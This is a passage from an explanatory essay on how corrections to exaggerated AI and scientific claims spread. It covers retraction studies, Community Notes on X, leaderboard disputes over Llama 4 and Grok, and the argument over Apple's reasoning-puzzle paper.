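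The tables contained plain errors too. Economists put stars next to an estimate to show how unlikely it would be if there were no real effect. The number of stars depends on the estimate divided by its standard error, a measure of its uncertainty. In Toner-Rodgers's table on materials discovery, the first estimate is 0.195 with a standard error of 0.105. The ratio is 1.86, too low for significance even at the 5 percent level, but the table gives it three stars, which mark the 1 percent level. In the table on prototypes, three of the four estimates starred at the 5 percent level don't reach it. Readers could have found these errors by doing the division themselves, but people seem to have discussed them publicly only after MIT's announcement.

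These signs are easy to overinterpret in hindsight. Wrong stars usually mean carelessness, and a referee who noticed them would probably have asked for a correction and got one. Clean results can come from a large, well-run experiment. Shindel thinks a comment section on arXiv could have exposed the paper much sooner, because materials scientists could have reached the economists discussing it. That might have helped, but Palgrave read the paper and posted his doubts publicly, and he still believed the study was real.

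### What private data prevents

Critics of the materials paper had only a PDF, unlike the students who checked the MIT exam paper. The paper did not name the company, so nobody could ask it whether the experiment had taken place. The data were confidential, so nobody could recalculate the 44 percent figure or check individual records for signs of fabrication. Economists often use confidential company data, so the secrecy was not suspicious in itself.

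This left critics able to argue only that the claims were implausible, and the author could have answered each argument without proving anything. He could have said that the company was unusual or that a friend there had helped him get access. He did tell people that an old classmate worked at the company. To go further, a critic would have had to publicly accuse a student of fraud on circumstantial evidence, which would have seriously harmed him if the accusation was wrong. A private email to his mentors was more sensible, and it worked because they could ask him questions that a stranger could not.

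They may also have had better evidence. Dugan and Lahart obtained two drafts that predate the preprint. In the April 2024 draft, the company's scientists worked in 421 teams, but in the September draft they worked in 221. The share of idea generation that the AI had taken over fell from "more than three-quarters" to 57 percent. Such changes can have innocent explanations, such as a new rule for which teams to include, but they give a supervisor something specific to ask about, and readers of the final version could not see them.

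Public criticism may still have helped indirectly, or at least publicity did. Elkan came across the paper because it was circulating widely, and he wrote his email a week after the Wall Street Journal featured its author. A less interesting fake paper whose data was also private might never have reached someone who knew enough to doubt it and was confident enough to write to a Nobel laureate.

A paper can be retracted quickly even when its data is private. One of the COVID-19 papers that Haunschild and Bornmann examined reported in May 2020 that the drug hydroxychloroquine increased the risk of complications. It relied on data from the company Surgisphere, and people on Twitter soon doubted it. Surgisphere refused to give an independent reviewer the full dataset, saying that this would breach its agreements with clients. The paper was retracted two weeks after publication. The critics never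 saw the data either, but the journal that published the paper could retract it when the company would not let anyone check the data.

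## Do corrections reach the people who saw the claim?

A correction helps people misled by a claim only if they hear about it. The large studies of retraction don't follow individual readers, so they can't measure reach directly. They use counts of mentions and citations instead, which give only a rough idea of it. Most of these counts also come from science at large, where journals often take years to retract a paper, whereas critics of an AI preprint may respond within days.

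### Attention around a retraction

In *Dynamics of Cross-Platform Attention to Retracted Papers*, Peng, Romero and Horvát (2021) tracked online mentions of 3,851 retracted papers from many fields. They matched each one with five unretracted papers from the same journal, with similar publication dates, numbers of authors and author reputations. In the six months after publication, the retracted papers got more mentions than the matched papers on social media, in the news, on blogs, and in reference works such as Wikipedia. They still got more mentions on Twitter when the researchers excluded critical tweets.

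People had stopped talking about most of these papers before the journals acted, and 93.6 percent got no mentions in the month before retraction. The retractions set off new posts, but these were mainly about the retractions. Excluding those posts, the retracted papers drew no more attention than unretracted ones, and their mentions declined no faster than before.

Peng and colleagues conclude that retraction is not an effective way to reduce online attention to bad papers. A retraction can't do much to reduce attention that has already faded, but it can still warn people who read the paper two years earlier. Some people heard about the retractions and posted about them, but nobody knows how many of them had seen the original claims.

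Serghiou, Marton and Ioannidis (2021), in *Media and social media attention to retracted articles according to Altmetric*, compared 3,097 retracted articles with their retraction notices using the Altmetric Attention Score, which combines news and social media mentions into one number. Articles and notices came out ahead about equally often, with the article scoring higher in 1,056 cases and the notice in 1,016. Of the 168 articles that scored above 20, which they called popular, 156 scored higher than their notices. The notices for ten of these popular articles got no attention.

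Some of that lopsided result arises because the 168 were chosen for the articles' high scores, not the notices'. The articles would therefore tend to score higher even if notices did just as well on average. The notices of these popular articles did better than most. About 35 percent of them also scored above 20, while three quarters of all notices scored 9 or less. Corrections of popular claims seem to be more popular than other corrections, though usually less popular than the claims themselves.

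An article's score also includes posts about its retraction. Serghiou and colleagues could separate posts made before the retraction from those made after it for articles that journals had retracted within the past year. Fifteen of these articles were already popular before the retraction, and 14 of them had pre-retraction scores higher than their retraction notices' scores.

The researchers also read the tweets about eight popular articles. Before the articles were retracted, none of the tweets were negative. Afterwards, all the tweets about five of the articles were negative, but two articles still received only neutral or favourable ones. One of these two reported that attractive branding gets schoolchildren to eat healthier food. It had 4 tweets before its retraction and 743 after, nearly all retweets of one sentence saying that stickers make children choose fruit over cookies.

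### Does attention speed up retraction?

If publicity made journals act sooner, it could help readers even when few of them saw the criticism. Zheng, Fu and colleagues, who also studied critical tweets before retractions, examined this in *Can news and social media attention reduce the influence of problematic research?* (2025). They collected 15,461 articles from 2012 to 2021, across all fields, that journals had retracted individually. Retraction took about two and a half years on average. Articles with a lot of attention in the news (at least nine mentions) or on X (at least four) were retracted sooner than similar articles with none. The difference for blogs was in the same direction but could have been due to chance.

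To find similar articles, the researchers used coarsened exact matching. They sorted measures such as citation counts into bands, compared only articles in the same bands, and dropped those without a match. Each prominent article was matched with three others from the same broad field, published within two years of it, with similarly ranked journals and most-cited authors. This rules out some explanations, such as that prominent articles were retracted sooner because they appeared in better journals.

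The comparison doesn't rule out differences the researchers didn't match on, and one of these is the reason for retraction. Mistakes accounted for 60.9 percent of retractions among articles prominent in the news and 32.0 percent among the matched articles. Journals retracted articles with mistakes after 783 days on average, against 1,142 days for falsification and manipulation. Applying the average delay for each reason to the two groups gives about 880 days for the prominent articles and 990 for the others. So the prominent articles would have been retracted about three and a half months sooner even if news coverage had no effect.

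The severity of an error could also matter, since a glaring mistake attracts journalists and is easy for an editor to confirm. An investigation might also lead to coverage, rather than coverage leading to an investigation. Articles that take longer to be retracted have more time to collect mentions, which biases the comparison against the finding. But every article in the study was eventually retracted, so the comparison can't show whether publicity makes retraction more likely.

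Zheng and colleagues suggest that critics prompted the journals to act, though they say they have not shown cause and effect. They report that 70 percent of the articles prominent on X had negative mentions, but their software looks for negative words, so it may have counted tweets that merely mentioned a disease or a death. When the group read tweets by hand in their other study, they found criticism of only 8.3 percent of the retracted articles that anyone had tweeted about. The two samples differ, but such a large gap suggests that the software counted many tweets that weren't critical.

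### Citations after a retraction

Zheng and colleagues found that publicity was associated with more later citations, although they had also expected it to reduce them. They compared 144 retracted articles that had at least four news mentions after the retraction, including mentions of the retraction notice, with retracted articles that had none. Citations per year rose in the first group and barely changed in the second. By their estimate, the ratio of citations after retraction to citations before it was about 1.9 times as high in the first group, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 2.8. Attention on X and blogs made no clear difference.

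Memon, West and O'Connor (2025), in *Are Widely Known Findings Easier to Retract?*, found that retraction reduces citations more when a paper is well known, as measured by its citations before the retraction. They matched 5,256 retracted papers with unretracted ones from the same journal, year and discipline that had the same number of citations at the time of the retraction, then compared how many citations each received over the next five years.

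Famous papers lose more citations partly because they have more to lose. A paper on course for 500 more citations loses 50 if a tenth of the people who would have cited it don't, and most papers would never have received 50. Memon and colleagues therefore also compared the percentage of citations lost. Papers with more than 30 citations lost a larger percentage than those with 1 to 8, but the group in between did not differ clearly from either. So the evidence that famous papers lose a larger percentage is weaker than the evidence that they lose more citations in total.

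The two studies can both be right because they make different comparisons. Suppose a paper got 10 citations a year before its retraction, would have reached 30 without it, and gets 15 instead. Zheng and colleagues would record a rise from 10, while Memon and colleagues would record a fall from the expected 30. Being covered in the news is also different from being highly cited.

Memon and colleagues expected their result because of a 2021 computer model by LaCroix, Geil and O'Connor. In the model, a false finding spreads like an infection. Everyone starts neutral, and pairs of people meet at random. A neutral person who meets a believer may become one, and a believer who meets someone who knows about the retraction may drop the belief. Neutral people never hear of the retraction before the finding, on the assumption that nobody bothers to tell them that a finding they haven't heard of is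 wrong. People also stop passing on news after a while.

A retraction therefore spreads only through people who believe the finding. Suppose someone who knows about the retraction talks to 20 people out of 100 before losing interest. If 10 of the 100 believe the finding, about 2 of the 20 will care about the retraction and be able to pass it on. If 80 believe it, about 16 will. In the model, a late retraction works better than an early one because the false finding has had time to gain believers.

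Critics of AI claims still have reason to respond quickly, because the model's result concerns what people believe in the end and leaves out any harm the false belief does in the meantime. Critics on social media also usually quote or link to the claim, so people can learn about the claim and the problem with it at the same time. In that case, the assumption that makes early retractions fail doesn't hold. The model is more useful as a warning about obscure claims, which may keep a few believers for years because nobody finds the correction interesting enough to repeat.

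Neither citation study separates approving citations from critical ones. A citation after retraction isn't always a failure, but it often is. Serghiou and colleagues mention a study of 25 retracted papers by the anaesthesiologist Scott Reuben, in which 74 percent of later citations did not clearly say the work had been retracted.

On Wikipedia it is easier to check whether readers get a warning. *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia* (Shi, Yu and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,181 citations of retracted papers on English Wikipedia. Editors had added about half of them before the retraction, and another fifth after it without any warning in the text. The citations in these two groups stayed uncorrected for a median of 3.68 years. The researchers counted a citation as corrected only if an editor removed it or put a visible warning in the body of the article, so a flag in the reference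 list did not count.

Wikipedia editors were quicker to fix citations of retracted papers that had attracted more attention on Twitter before retraction, and slower to fix citations of those with many academic citations. The second result counts against the idea that well-known findings are easier to retract. Researchers in a field may hear about a famous retraction from one another, while Wikipedia editors may hesitate to remove a highly cited paper.

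### Community Notes

Community Notes, a fact-checking system on X, puts the correction directly below the claim. Volunteers write notes about misleading posts and rate one another's notes. X displays a note only if people whose ratings usually differ agree that it is helpful. Studies of the system cover posts on all subjects, not AI claims in particular.

Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, tracked 40,078 posts from the spring of 2023 for which someone had proposed a note. X displayed notes on 6,757 of them. To estimate how each of these would have fared without a note, the researchers compared it with a weighted average of several posts that never got one. They chose the weights so that the average closely matched the noted post's history up to the moment the note appeared, so any later gap between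 the two is probably due to the note.

After a note appeared, a post got 46.1 percent fewer reposts than it would have otherwise. Over the post's whole life, the reduction was 11.6 percent, because only about a quarter of the expected reposts (11.6 / 46.1) were still to come when the note appeared.

Posts that received a note averaged 2.73 million views by two days after the note appeared, but only about 1 million of those views came after the note. So fewer than two in five views came with the correction attached. That share is a rough upper limit on the correction's reach, since some later viewers may not have read the note.

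Speed made a large difference, as the reductions in reposts show:

| Time from post to note | Fewer reposts after the note | Fewer reposts in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1–12 hours | 49.6 percent | 24.9 percent |
| 12–23 hours | 44.1 percent | 12.3 percent |
| 23–47 hours | 38.8 percent | 4.3 percent |
| Over 47 hours | 6.2 percent | 0.1 percent |

Posts that get early notes may differ from others in ways that Slaughter and colleagues could not adjust for. Even so, a note added after two days comes too late to prevent earlier reposts.

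In *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media*, Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2024) found a larger effect, with notes reducing subsequent reposts by 62.0 percent. They used a different method and covered a longer period, from October 2022 to June 2024. The two groups' estimates are fairly close for the months both studied, and the effect seems to have grown later. Chuai and colleagues also found that the median note appeared 18.1 hours after the post, but half of the reposts in a post's first 36 hours came within about 6 hours.

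Such delays may explain why the evidence on total engagement is mixed. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) mentions another analysis from Chuai's group that found no effect on engagement with misinformation. Notes roughly doubled the odds that users deleted their posts. Deletion protects new readers, but it removes the note along with the claim, so people who return to check the post find neither.

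Only 13.55 percent of posts with at least one proposed note have ever had one displayed, according to figures cited in *The Benefit of Collective Intelligence in Community-Based Content Moderation* (2026). Some of the rejected notes were surely wrong or unnecessary, so the other 86.45 percent isn't the share of misleading posts that go uncorrected.

X now lets AI systems write notes, which should shorten the wait for a note but not the wait for raters to judge it. For posts about health, *Better with Experience* (2026) puts the median wait for a note at 6 to 7 hours, and the wait for the raters' verdict at another 6 to 7.

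Another way to save time is to reuse notes. X already shows a note on other posts that contain the same image or video, which could suit AI claims because they often circulate as charts. Arora, Aouidef and Goel (2026) tried to do the same for text claims in *Community Notes Across Platforms*. Of 340 claims that had received notes on X, they found 140 on Bluesky, a rival network, in 916 posts. For 438 of those posts, a helpful note already existed on X when the post appeared. When the researchers' automatic system matched a note to a post, it was right about 73 percent of the time, so more than a quarter of its notes would have appeared on the wrong posts.

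### Corrections of AI papers

Public critics of AI work much faster than journals do, but interest in a post on X also fades much faster than interest in a journal article. Chowdhuri and colleagues published their critique of the GPT-4 exam paper only a day after Drori announced the paper on Twitter, but his post got over 500 retweets in its first day. If the post spread like those that Chuai and colleagues studied, most of its retweets came before the critique. Many of the people who saw the post may have heard about the problems later, because the critique also got a lot of attention, but nobody has measured how many saw both.

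Evidence on citations in AI is mostly anecdotal. Schaeffer and colleagues mention a critique from the online journal Distill, *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*. It has 2 percent as many citations as the paper it responds to, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), which is about images altered slightly to fool a classifier. At least 98 percent of the papers that cite the original therefore don't cite the critique. As its title suggests, the critique qualifies the original but doesn't refute it, so researchers could reasonably cite the original alone.

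Some corrections are hard to cite. When a 2024 paper proposed a new optimizer, the procedure that adjusts a model during training, another researcher found that its authors had badly tuned the standard optimizer they compared it with. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, he never documented this outside Twitter. Someone who finds the paper through a search engine or a reference list is unlikely to see his objection. Similarly, Doc2Vec is a much-cited method whose second author disowned some of the results, but a reader has to piece the story together from comments scattered across the internet.

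### What language models know about retractions

People increasingly ask language models to find and summarise research, so a correction may also have to reach the models. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three models the titles and abstracts of 161 retracted articles from science in general and asked whether each had been retracted. He chose articles that had attracted a lot of attention online and whose retractions were at least nine months older than the models' training data, so that the models had a good chance of having learned about the retractions.

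OpenAI's GPT OSS 120B recognised 18 percent of the retractions, Google's Gemma 3 27B 16 percent, and DeepSeek R1 70B 12 percent. All three missed the same 125 articles. When a model did recognise a retraction, the reasons it gave were usually wrong. For example, Gemma attributed the retraction of a famous superconductivity paper to fabricated data, a reason the journal's notice did not give.

These results may slightly understate what the models can recall about retractions. The models often answered that nothing in the text indicated a retraction, so they may have been interpreting Thelwall's question as a request to look for a notice in the abstract rather than to recall one. They also had no internet access, whereas a chatbot that searches the web could look up an article's status, though it might not do so.

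False alarms were rare when Thelwall tested the models on 34,070 other articles from eight journals. Given the full text, the models wrongly labeled an article as retracted in about 0.1 percent of their usable answers. A model's report that an article has been retracted is therefore worth taking seriously, even if its explanation is not, but its failure to mention a retraction is very weak evidence that there wasn't one.

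The second set accidentally included three articles that really had been retracted, each with the word "RETRACTED" at the start of its title. The models got eight of nine answers right when given the full text. A label in the title also helps people because it stays with the paper in search results and reference lists. Unlike bioRxiv, arXiv doesn't add this label to earlier versions of withdrawn papers, so the original version of Zhang and colleagues' exam paper still reports GPT-4's perfect score under an unchanged title.

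## What rewards overclaiming, and what rewards debunking?

Corrections often arrive after most people have stopped paying attention, so those who overclaim may keep much of what they gained, such as citations for a researcher or customers and investors for a company. Critics can benefit too, and careful criticism doesn't always benefit them most.

### What a popular post is worth to a researcher

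AI researchers publish far more papers than anyone can read, and some rely on a few accounts on X to pick out the interesting ones. Weissburg, Arora and colleagues (2024) studied two accounts with large audiences, AK and Aran Komatsuzaki, in *AI/ML Influencers Have a Place in the Academic Process*. Both regularly share other people's new preprints, half of them within a day of their release on arXiv.

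The researchers compared each shared paper with a similar one that the accounts had not shared. Both papers had to come from the same year and the same conference or journal, and their authors had to be similar in number and citation record. Within those limits, they matched papers as closely as possible on the topic of their titles and abstracts. They found matches for 6,890 of the papers AK shared and 955 of those Komatsuzaki shared.

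The median paper that AK shared had 24 citations, against 14 for its comparison group. The figures for Komatsuzaki were 31 and 12. The two results are not independent, because AK had also shared 65 percent of the papers Komatsuzaki shared.

AK and Komatsuzaki choose what to share, so their posts may not have caused the difference in citations. If they are good at spotting papers that will become popular, those papers would have been cited more anyway. Weissburg and colleagues tried to rule this out by comparing peer reviewers' scores, which they could find for both papers in 939 pairs. The scores did not differ clearly between the groups, so the reviewers probably did not think the shared papers were much better.

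They also used the scores to adjust their estimate. They assumed that a post on X can't change a review score, so any gap in the scores must come from hidden differences between the papers. They then subtracted that gap. Before this adjustment, shared papers were 19 percentage points more likely to be in the more-cited half. The adjusted estimates were smaller but still above zero.

The adjustment works only if the hidden differences affect review scores and citations alike. A fashionable topic, a famous laboratory or a striking demonstration may attract citations without impressing reviewers. Weissburg and colleagues list hype among the things they could not measure, and an account looking for interesting papers might be drawn to it.

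A randomised trial avoids this problem, because chance decides which papers get a post. Weissburg and colleagues cite two such trials, from 2016 and 2023, that found no significant effect of tweets on citations. They argue that AI is different, since its researchers use X more and the two accounts have many more followers than those in earlier studies. That is plausible, but nobody has randomised these accounts' posts. AK could do so by choosing at random which borderline papers to post, then comparing citations after a few years.

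Even if the posts do cause citations, the study did not test whether exaggerated papers are more likely to be shared. Authors who want to be noticed by people skimming the day's preprints have an obvious reason to write a bold abstract, but a bold abstract can also be accurate.

### Llama 4 on the leaderboard

The link between a flattering number and a reward is clearer for companies, because they advertise the number. On 5 April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model that anyone could download. Meta's launch post, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), advertised a score of 1417 on LMArena, a public leaderboard formerly called Chatbot Arena.

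Visitors to LMArena type a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A statistical method turns the votes into scores. A model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64 percent of their contests.

The score of 1417 came from an "experimental chat version" of Maverick, which Meta had not released. Meta said so in the same sentence as the score, but readers had to guess that the downloadable version was a different model.

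Within two days, testers reported that Maverick behaved differently on LMArena than elsewhere. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the contests and said that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to human voters (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). The experimental version gave long, heavily formatted answers with a lot of emojis, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). When LMArena applied a setting that discounts length and formatting, the experimental version fell from second place to fifth. The downloadable version ranked 32nd by 12 April.

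The drop from second to 32nd makes the model look worse than it was. The Decoder pointed out that the gaps between neighbouring models were often tiny, and that some older systems ranked above widely used models from Anthropic. On a broader index, the released model ranked 15th of 101 at its launch, according to *Llama 4 Maverick* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress.

Public critics exposed the mismatch within a week, and this seems to have hurt Meta. Yann LeCun, its departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. *Ex-Meta AI Chief Slams New Boss as ‘Young’ and ‘Inexperienced’* (Small, 2026) reports that LeCun also said Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive,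 had sidelined the whole generative AI organisation.

LeCun was not a neutral witness, since he was leaving to found his own company and was openly critical of Meta's management. It is also unclear how much of the penalty was for the leaderboard score, because Llama 4 had disappointed people in other ways. On the longest stories in one comprehension test, Maverick answered 28.1 percent of the questions correctly, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 90.6 percent correctly. A company whose model is good in most respects might be penalized less for a similar score.

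### Why the best of several scores is too high

Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that Meta had tested 27 private variants on the leaderboard in the run-up to Llama 4, and that Google had tested ten between January and March. Developers could see the scores, publish the model that did best and keep the others secret.

Choosing this way inflates the score even if all the variants are equally good. Suppose each has a true score of 1300, but because the number of votes is limited, its measured score is typically off by about 10 points in either direction (a standard deviation of 10). One variant is as likely to score too low as too high. With 27 variants, the chance that every one of them scores below 1300 is one in 2²⁷, or about one in 134 million. The best score is almost certain to be too high, by an amount that grows with the number of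 variants:

| Variants tested | Average excess of the best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 2 | 6 points |
| 5 | 12 points |
| 10 | 15 points |
| 27 | 20 points |

The excess shrinks if people keep voting after the model's release. The average excess halves, from 20 points to 10 in the last row, once the chosen model has collected as many new votes as it had during testing. But a launch post still shows the original score, and most people see the score when it is most inflated.

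Singh and colleagues disagreed with Arena, the leaderboard's operator, about how large the effect was in practice. A section summary in *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives a gain of about 100 points from ten variants, but the main text gives about 50 points from twenty. More variants can't produce a smaller gain under the same assumptions, so at least one figure must be wrong or come from a different simulation. Arena objected in *Our response* that Singh and colleagues had chosen the spread of scores arbitrarily. By Arena's own estimate, the gain is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and it fades to zero as new votes arrive.

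Arena's estimate is about right for luck alone. With 3,000 votes, a score is typically off by about 6 points, so the best of 50 scores is about 14 points too high on average. To gain 100 points from ten variants, a developer would need their scores to have a standard deviation of about 65. Most of that spread would have to come from real differences in how much voters like the answers.

Arena considers it good if testing helps developers find their best model. That is true if the model voters like best is also the most useful one, which Llama 4's emojis give reason to doubt. Singh and colleagues also trained a small model on different mixtures of data. Raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70 percent lifted its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, from 23.5 to 49.9 percent, but helped little on other tasks. Arena replied that an AI judge marks ArenaHard, so the gain might not carry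 over to human votes. That is a fair objection to the number, but the experiment still shows that a developer can train for this style of test without improving a model much elsewhere.

The two sides also argued about a small experiment in which Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Arena answered that the difference was within the normal margin of error. It was, but this doesn't rebut the criticism, because random error makes the best of several scores too high.

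Arena denied favouring large companies and said that any developer could submit as many variants as its capacity allowed, under a policy that had been public since March 2024. Singh and colleagues found no private models from academic laboratories and suspected that only some developers knew they could test this way. Arena also stressed that it publishes scores only for models that developers release. This answer disappointed Willison because it did not address developers testing dozens of models and publishing only the winner. It was also hard to reconcile with Llama 4's ranking, since an unreleased version had been in second place a few weeks earlier.

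The criticism changed Arena's rules somewhat. Arena promised that if a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, it would label the released model's score "provisional" until the model had received 2,000 new votes. It did not accept the recommendation to publish every variant's score.

### Grok 4.5 and a test its seller owned

A company has even more control over a score when it owns the benchmark. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, launched Grok 4.5 on 8 July 2026 after acquiring Cursor, which makes a popular programming tool. Cursor also runs CursorBench, a test of AI coding agents. Epoch AI says the tasks come from real sessions in Cursor's software.

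Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* included a benchmark chart and two footnotes. In the second footnote, Cursor disclosed that it had accidentally trained the model on an earlier snapshot of its own codebase. This gave Grok 4.5 an advantage on CursorBench, though Cursor did not know how large. A model that has already seen a codebase may find its way around it more easily, even if it hasn't seen the test solutions. Cursor said it had removed the data for future models, and it left CursorBench out of the announcement.

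Cursor did publish the score elsewhere. The chart caption on its product page, *Grok 4.5*, lists CursorBench among the results. On the public leaderboard, Cursor ranked the model seventh with 66.7 percent, level with one setting of Anthropic's Opus 5. It put an asterisk beside the model's name and an explanation under the table. Someone who saw only a screenshot of the top rows would not know what the asterisk meant.

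Cursor deserves some credit for this disclosure. Outsiders could not have inspected the training data, and nothing suggests that anyone had noticed the problem before the company reported it. If critics treat a company that admits a mistake as harshly as one that hides it, other companies will learn not to disclose their own mistakes.

Six weeks later, Musk announced on X that the next version, Grok 4.6, had taken first place on CursorBench. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Grok 4.6 tops CursorBench at $2.81 per task, far below rivals* (2026) gives its score as 70.8 percent, against 70.5 for the runner-up, Anthropic's Fable 5. Cursor warns on its leaderboard that such small differences may not mean anything. Price was a better selling point, since the runner-up cost about six times as much per task.

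Cursor later replaced the tasks with longer ones in CursorBench 4.0. Grok 4.6 scored 41.4 percent on these at its highest setting. Opus 5, which Grok had narrowly beaten on the old tasks, scored 46.6 percent. This shows that a lead of less than a point meant little. It doesn't show that Grok had an unfair advantage before, because the new tasks require somewhat different skills. Cursor also deserves credit for publishing a table on which the best Grok model came 20th.

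### What critics earn

Critics can overclaim too, by giving verdicts harsher than the facts support. The newsletter Interconnects' *Llama 4* called Meta's use of the experimental version "sneaky" and the results "fake". "Sneaky" is a reasonable opinion, but the votes were real. The problem was that people had cast them for a model that nobody could download. heise online's headline, *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, is also an overclaim, and more people read headlines than articles. The article explains that LMArena did not specifically forbid customised models and that Meta had labelled its entry as experimental.

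Publications can sell scepticism too. The Decoder's article on Llama 4 ends with an invitation to subscribe for "hype-free coverage". A publication whose readers pay for doubt has a reason to supply it, though being wrong repeatedly could damage its reputation. The Decoder updated this article when new evidence favoured Meta. The testing company Artificial Analysis had marked some correct answers as wrong because the models phrased them as "The best answer is A". After it changed the rule, the score of Llama 4 Scout, a smaller model than Maverick, rose from 36 to 43. Anyone who had posted the lower score as proof of failure had little to gain from posting the higher one.

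Critics often get much less reward for careful work. Schaeffer and colleagues report that the researcher who found the badly tuned comparison in the 2024 optimizer paper left his finding on Twitter because he thought the research community would not value a publication about it. The tweet took a few minutes, but to write a convincing paper he would have had to tune both optimizers on several models and answer reviewers' questions, only to show that a new method was less impressive than it looked.

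Reviewers can also discourage critical work. Schaeffer and colleagues describe a researcher who sent a critical study to a journal that explicitly invites such work, and who still had to push back hard against reviewers' indifference. Sometimes a reviewer is connected to the work being criticized. These are anecdotes from advocates of a refutations track, and there are counterexamples. A critique that found many claimed improvements in deep reinforcement learning to be illusory won an award, and the NeurIPS conference accepted *The Leaderboard Illusion*. But the first challenged a whole field and the second challenged the most famous leaderboard in its field, so someone who corrects a single table in a single paper can't expect the same reception.

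Critics gain the least from finding that a claim holds up, because few people would share a post whose author reran an experiment and got the same answer. If critics publish only their failures to reproduce a result, readers see a biased sample, much as the best of 27 scores is too high. Suppose 20 people independently test a sound claim, and each has a 5 percent chance of making a mistake that causes the test to fail. The chance that at least one of them gets a false failure is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. If only those who get a false failure post their results, the public hears only that the claim failed.

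### Why interested critics are still useful

Most of the team behind *The Leaderboard Illusion* worked for Cohere, a company whose models compete on the leaderboard the paper criticised. Singh and colleagues disclosed this, and it also explains how they found the problem. They noticed that visitors were seeing Cohere's model less often than competitors' models, asked the organisers why, and learned during that discussion that some companies were testing variants privately. A neutral academic with no model on the leaderboard would probably have had no reason to spend months analysing two million contests.

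Rivals also know where to look, because they have faced the same temptations. In October 2025, for example, they quickly objected when OpenAI staff overstated what GPT-5 had done on open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. A critic's motive doesn't matter to the claim that Meta tested 27 variants, because other people can check it against the data. Motive matters more for judgements that are harder to check, such as which figure to put in a summary. Cohere's researchers put the 100-point gain in theirs, and Arena, which also had a reputation to protect, replied with a figure of 11 points. Readers who saw both could work out the assumptions behind each figure, and would have learned much less from either side alone.

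Competition works less well against faults that the competitors share. Singh and colleagues name Google, OpenAI and Amazon along with Meta as the main beneficiaries of private testing, so none of them had much reason to complain about it. Cohere had never tested a private variant before the study, so it had little to lose by complaining.

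## Whose criticism is believed?

Few people who follow a dispute about an AI claim rerun the experiment, so most have to decide whom to believe. A critic can have at least four kinds of authority.

A critic's credentials, such as a doctorate or a job at a well-known laboratory, show what the person can usually do, so they bear on any one argument only indirectly. Other critics know the facts firsthand because they own the dataset or run the site in question. Thomas Bloom, for example, runs the Erdős problems website that OpenAI staff misread. A large audience gets a criticism heard, but it is not evidence that the criticism is right. If a critic offers a test that others can rerun, it hardly matters who the critic is, and people could time Sakana's kernels without knowing @main_horse's real name.

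In June 2025 a paper from Apple set off an argument in which people appealed to all four.

### Apple's puzzles

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out a long chain of working before it answers. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) reported that the accuracy of these models collapses to near zero once a puzzle passes a certain difficulty. They used puzzles because they could raise the difficulty in small steps, and because standard mathematics tests are often contaminated, meaning that models may have seen the questions in training.

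Two of their four puzzles mattered most in the argument. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of *n* disks takes at least 2^*n* − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles that minimum. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too.

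The models had to list every move, and a simulator checked the list. The researchers analysed 25 samples per model at each difficulty and let Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 write up to 64,000 tokens, the short chunks of text that models read and produce. On easy puzzles, ordinary models did at least as well as reasoning models. Reasoning models did better on medium puzzles, and both kinds failed on hard ones. Claude solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi almost every time, but the models began to fail at around eight disks.

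Two other results surprised the researchers. Near the point of collapse, the models wrote less reasoning, although they were well below their length limit. When the prompt spelled out the algorithm for solving the puzzle, the models still failed at about the same point.

Shojaee and colleagues concluded from four puzzles that current methods may face "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning". That is a broad conclusion to draw from puzzles they call a narrow slice of reasoning tasks.

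### A pseudonym and a joke

A pseudonymous X user, @scaling01, reran the Tower of Hanoi with Apple's prompts. Each move takes about ten tokens, so the 8,191 moves for 13 disks take about 82,000 tokens, more than Apple allowed. @scaling01 argued that the models score zero above 13 disks because they cannot write out the answer. The user also found that a model sometimes described the pattern and then stopped, writing that the full list would be too long.

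The objection about River Crossing was simpler. Apple had used a three-seat boat for all the larger puzzles, and with that boat, puzzles with six or more pairs have no solution. The simulator had still marked the models wrong for not solving them.

Both objections appeared in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a short reply dated 10 June. Alex Lawsen worked at Open Philanthropy, a funding organisation, and had Anthropic's model Claude Opus do most of the writing. He originally listed "C. Opus" as first author, but arXiv does not allow AI authors, so a later version moved Claude to a footnote. Lawsen also ran a small experiment in which he asked several models for a program that would print the solution for 15 disks, rather than for a list of moves. They nearly always succeeded, though he admitted he had run too few trials for a firm result.

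The first version made a serious mistake by assuming that a model would write out the whole list of moves so far at every step, which would use up 64,000 tokens at about seven disks. The models happened to start failing at almost exactly that point, so the token limit seemed to explain Apple's main result. Commenters pointed out that models don't write this way. Without the assumption, they would reach the limit at 12 or 13 disks. Lawsen conceded in the revised version that most models fail well before that, and argued instead that they choose to stop early. He also reported that the bad assumption wasn't in Claude's draft and had been suggested by a human who read it.

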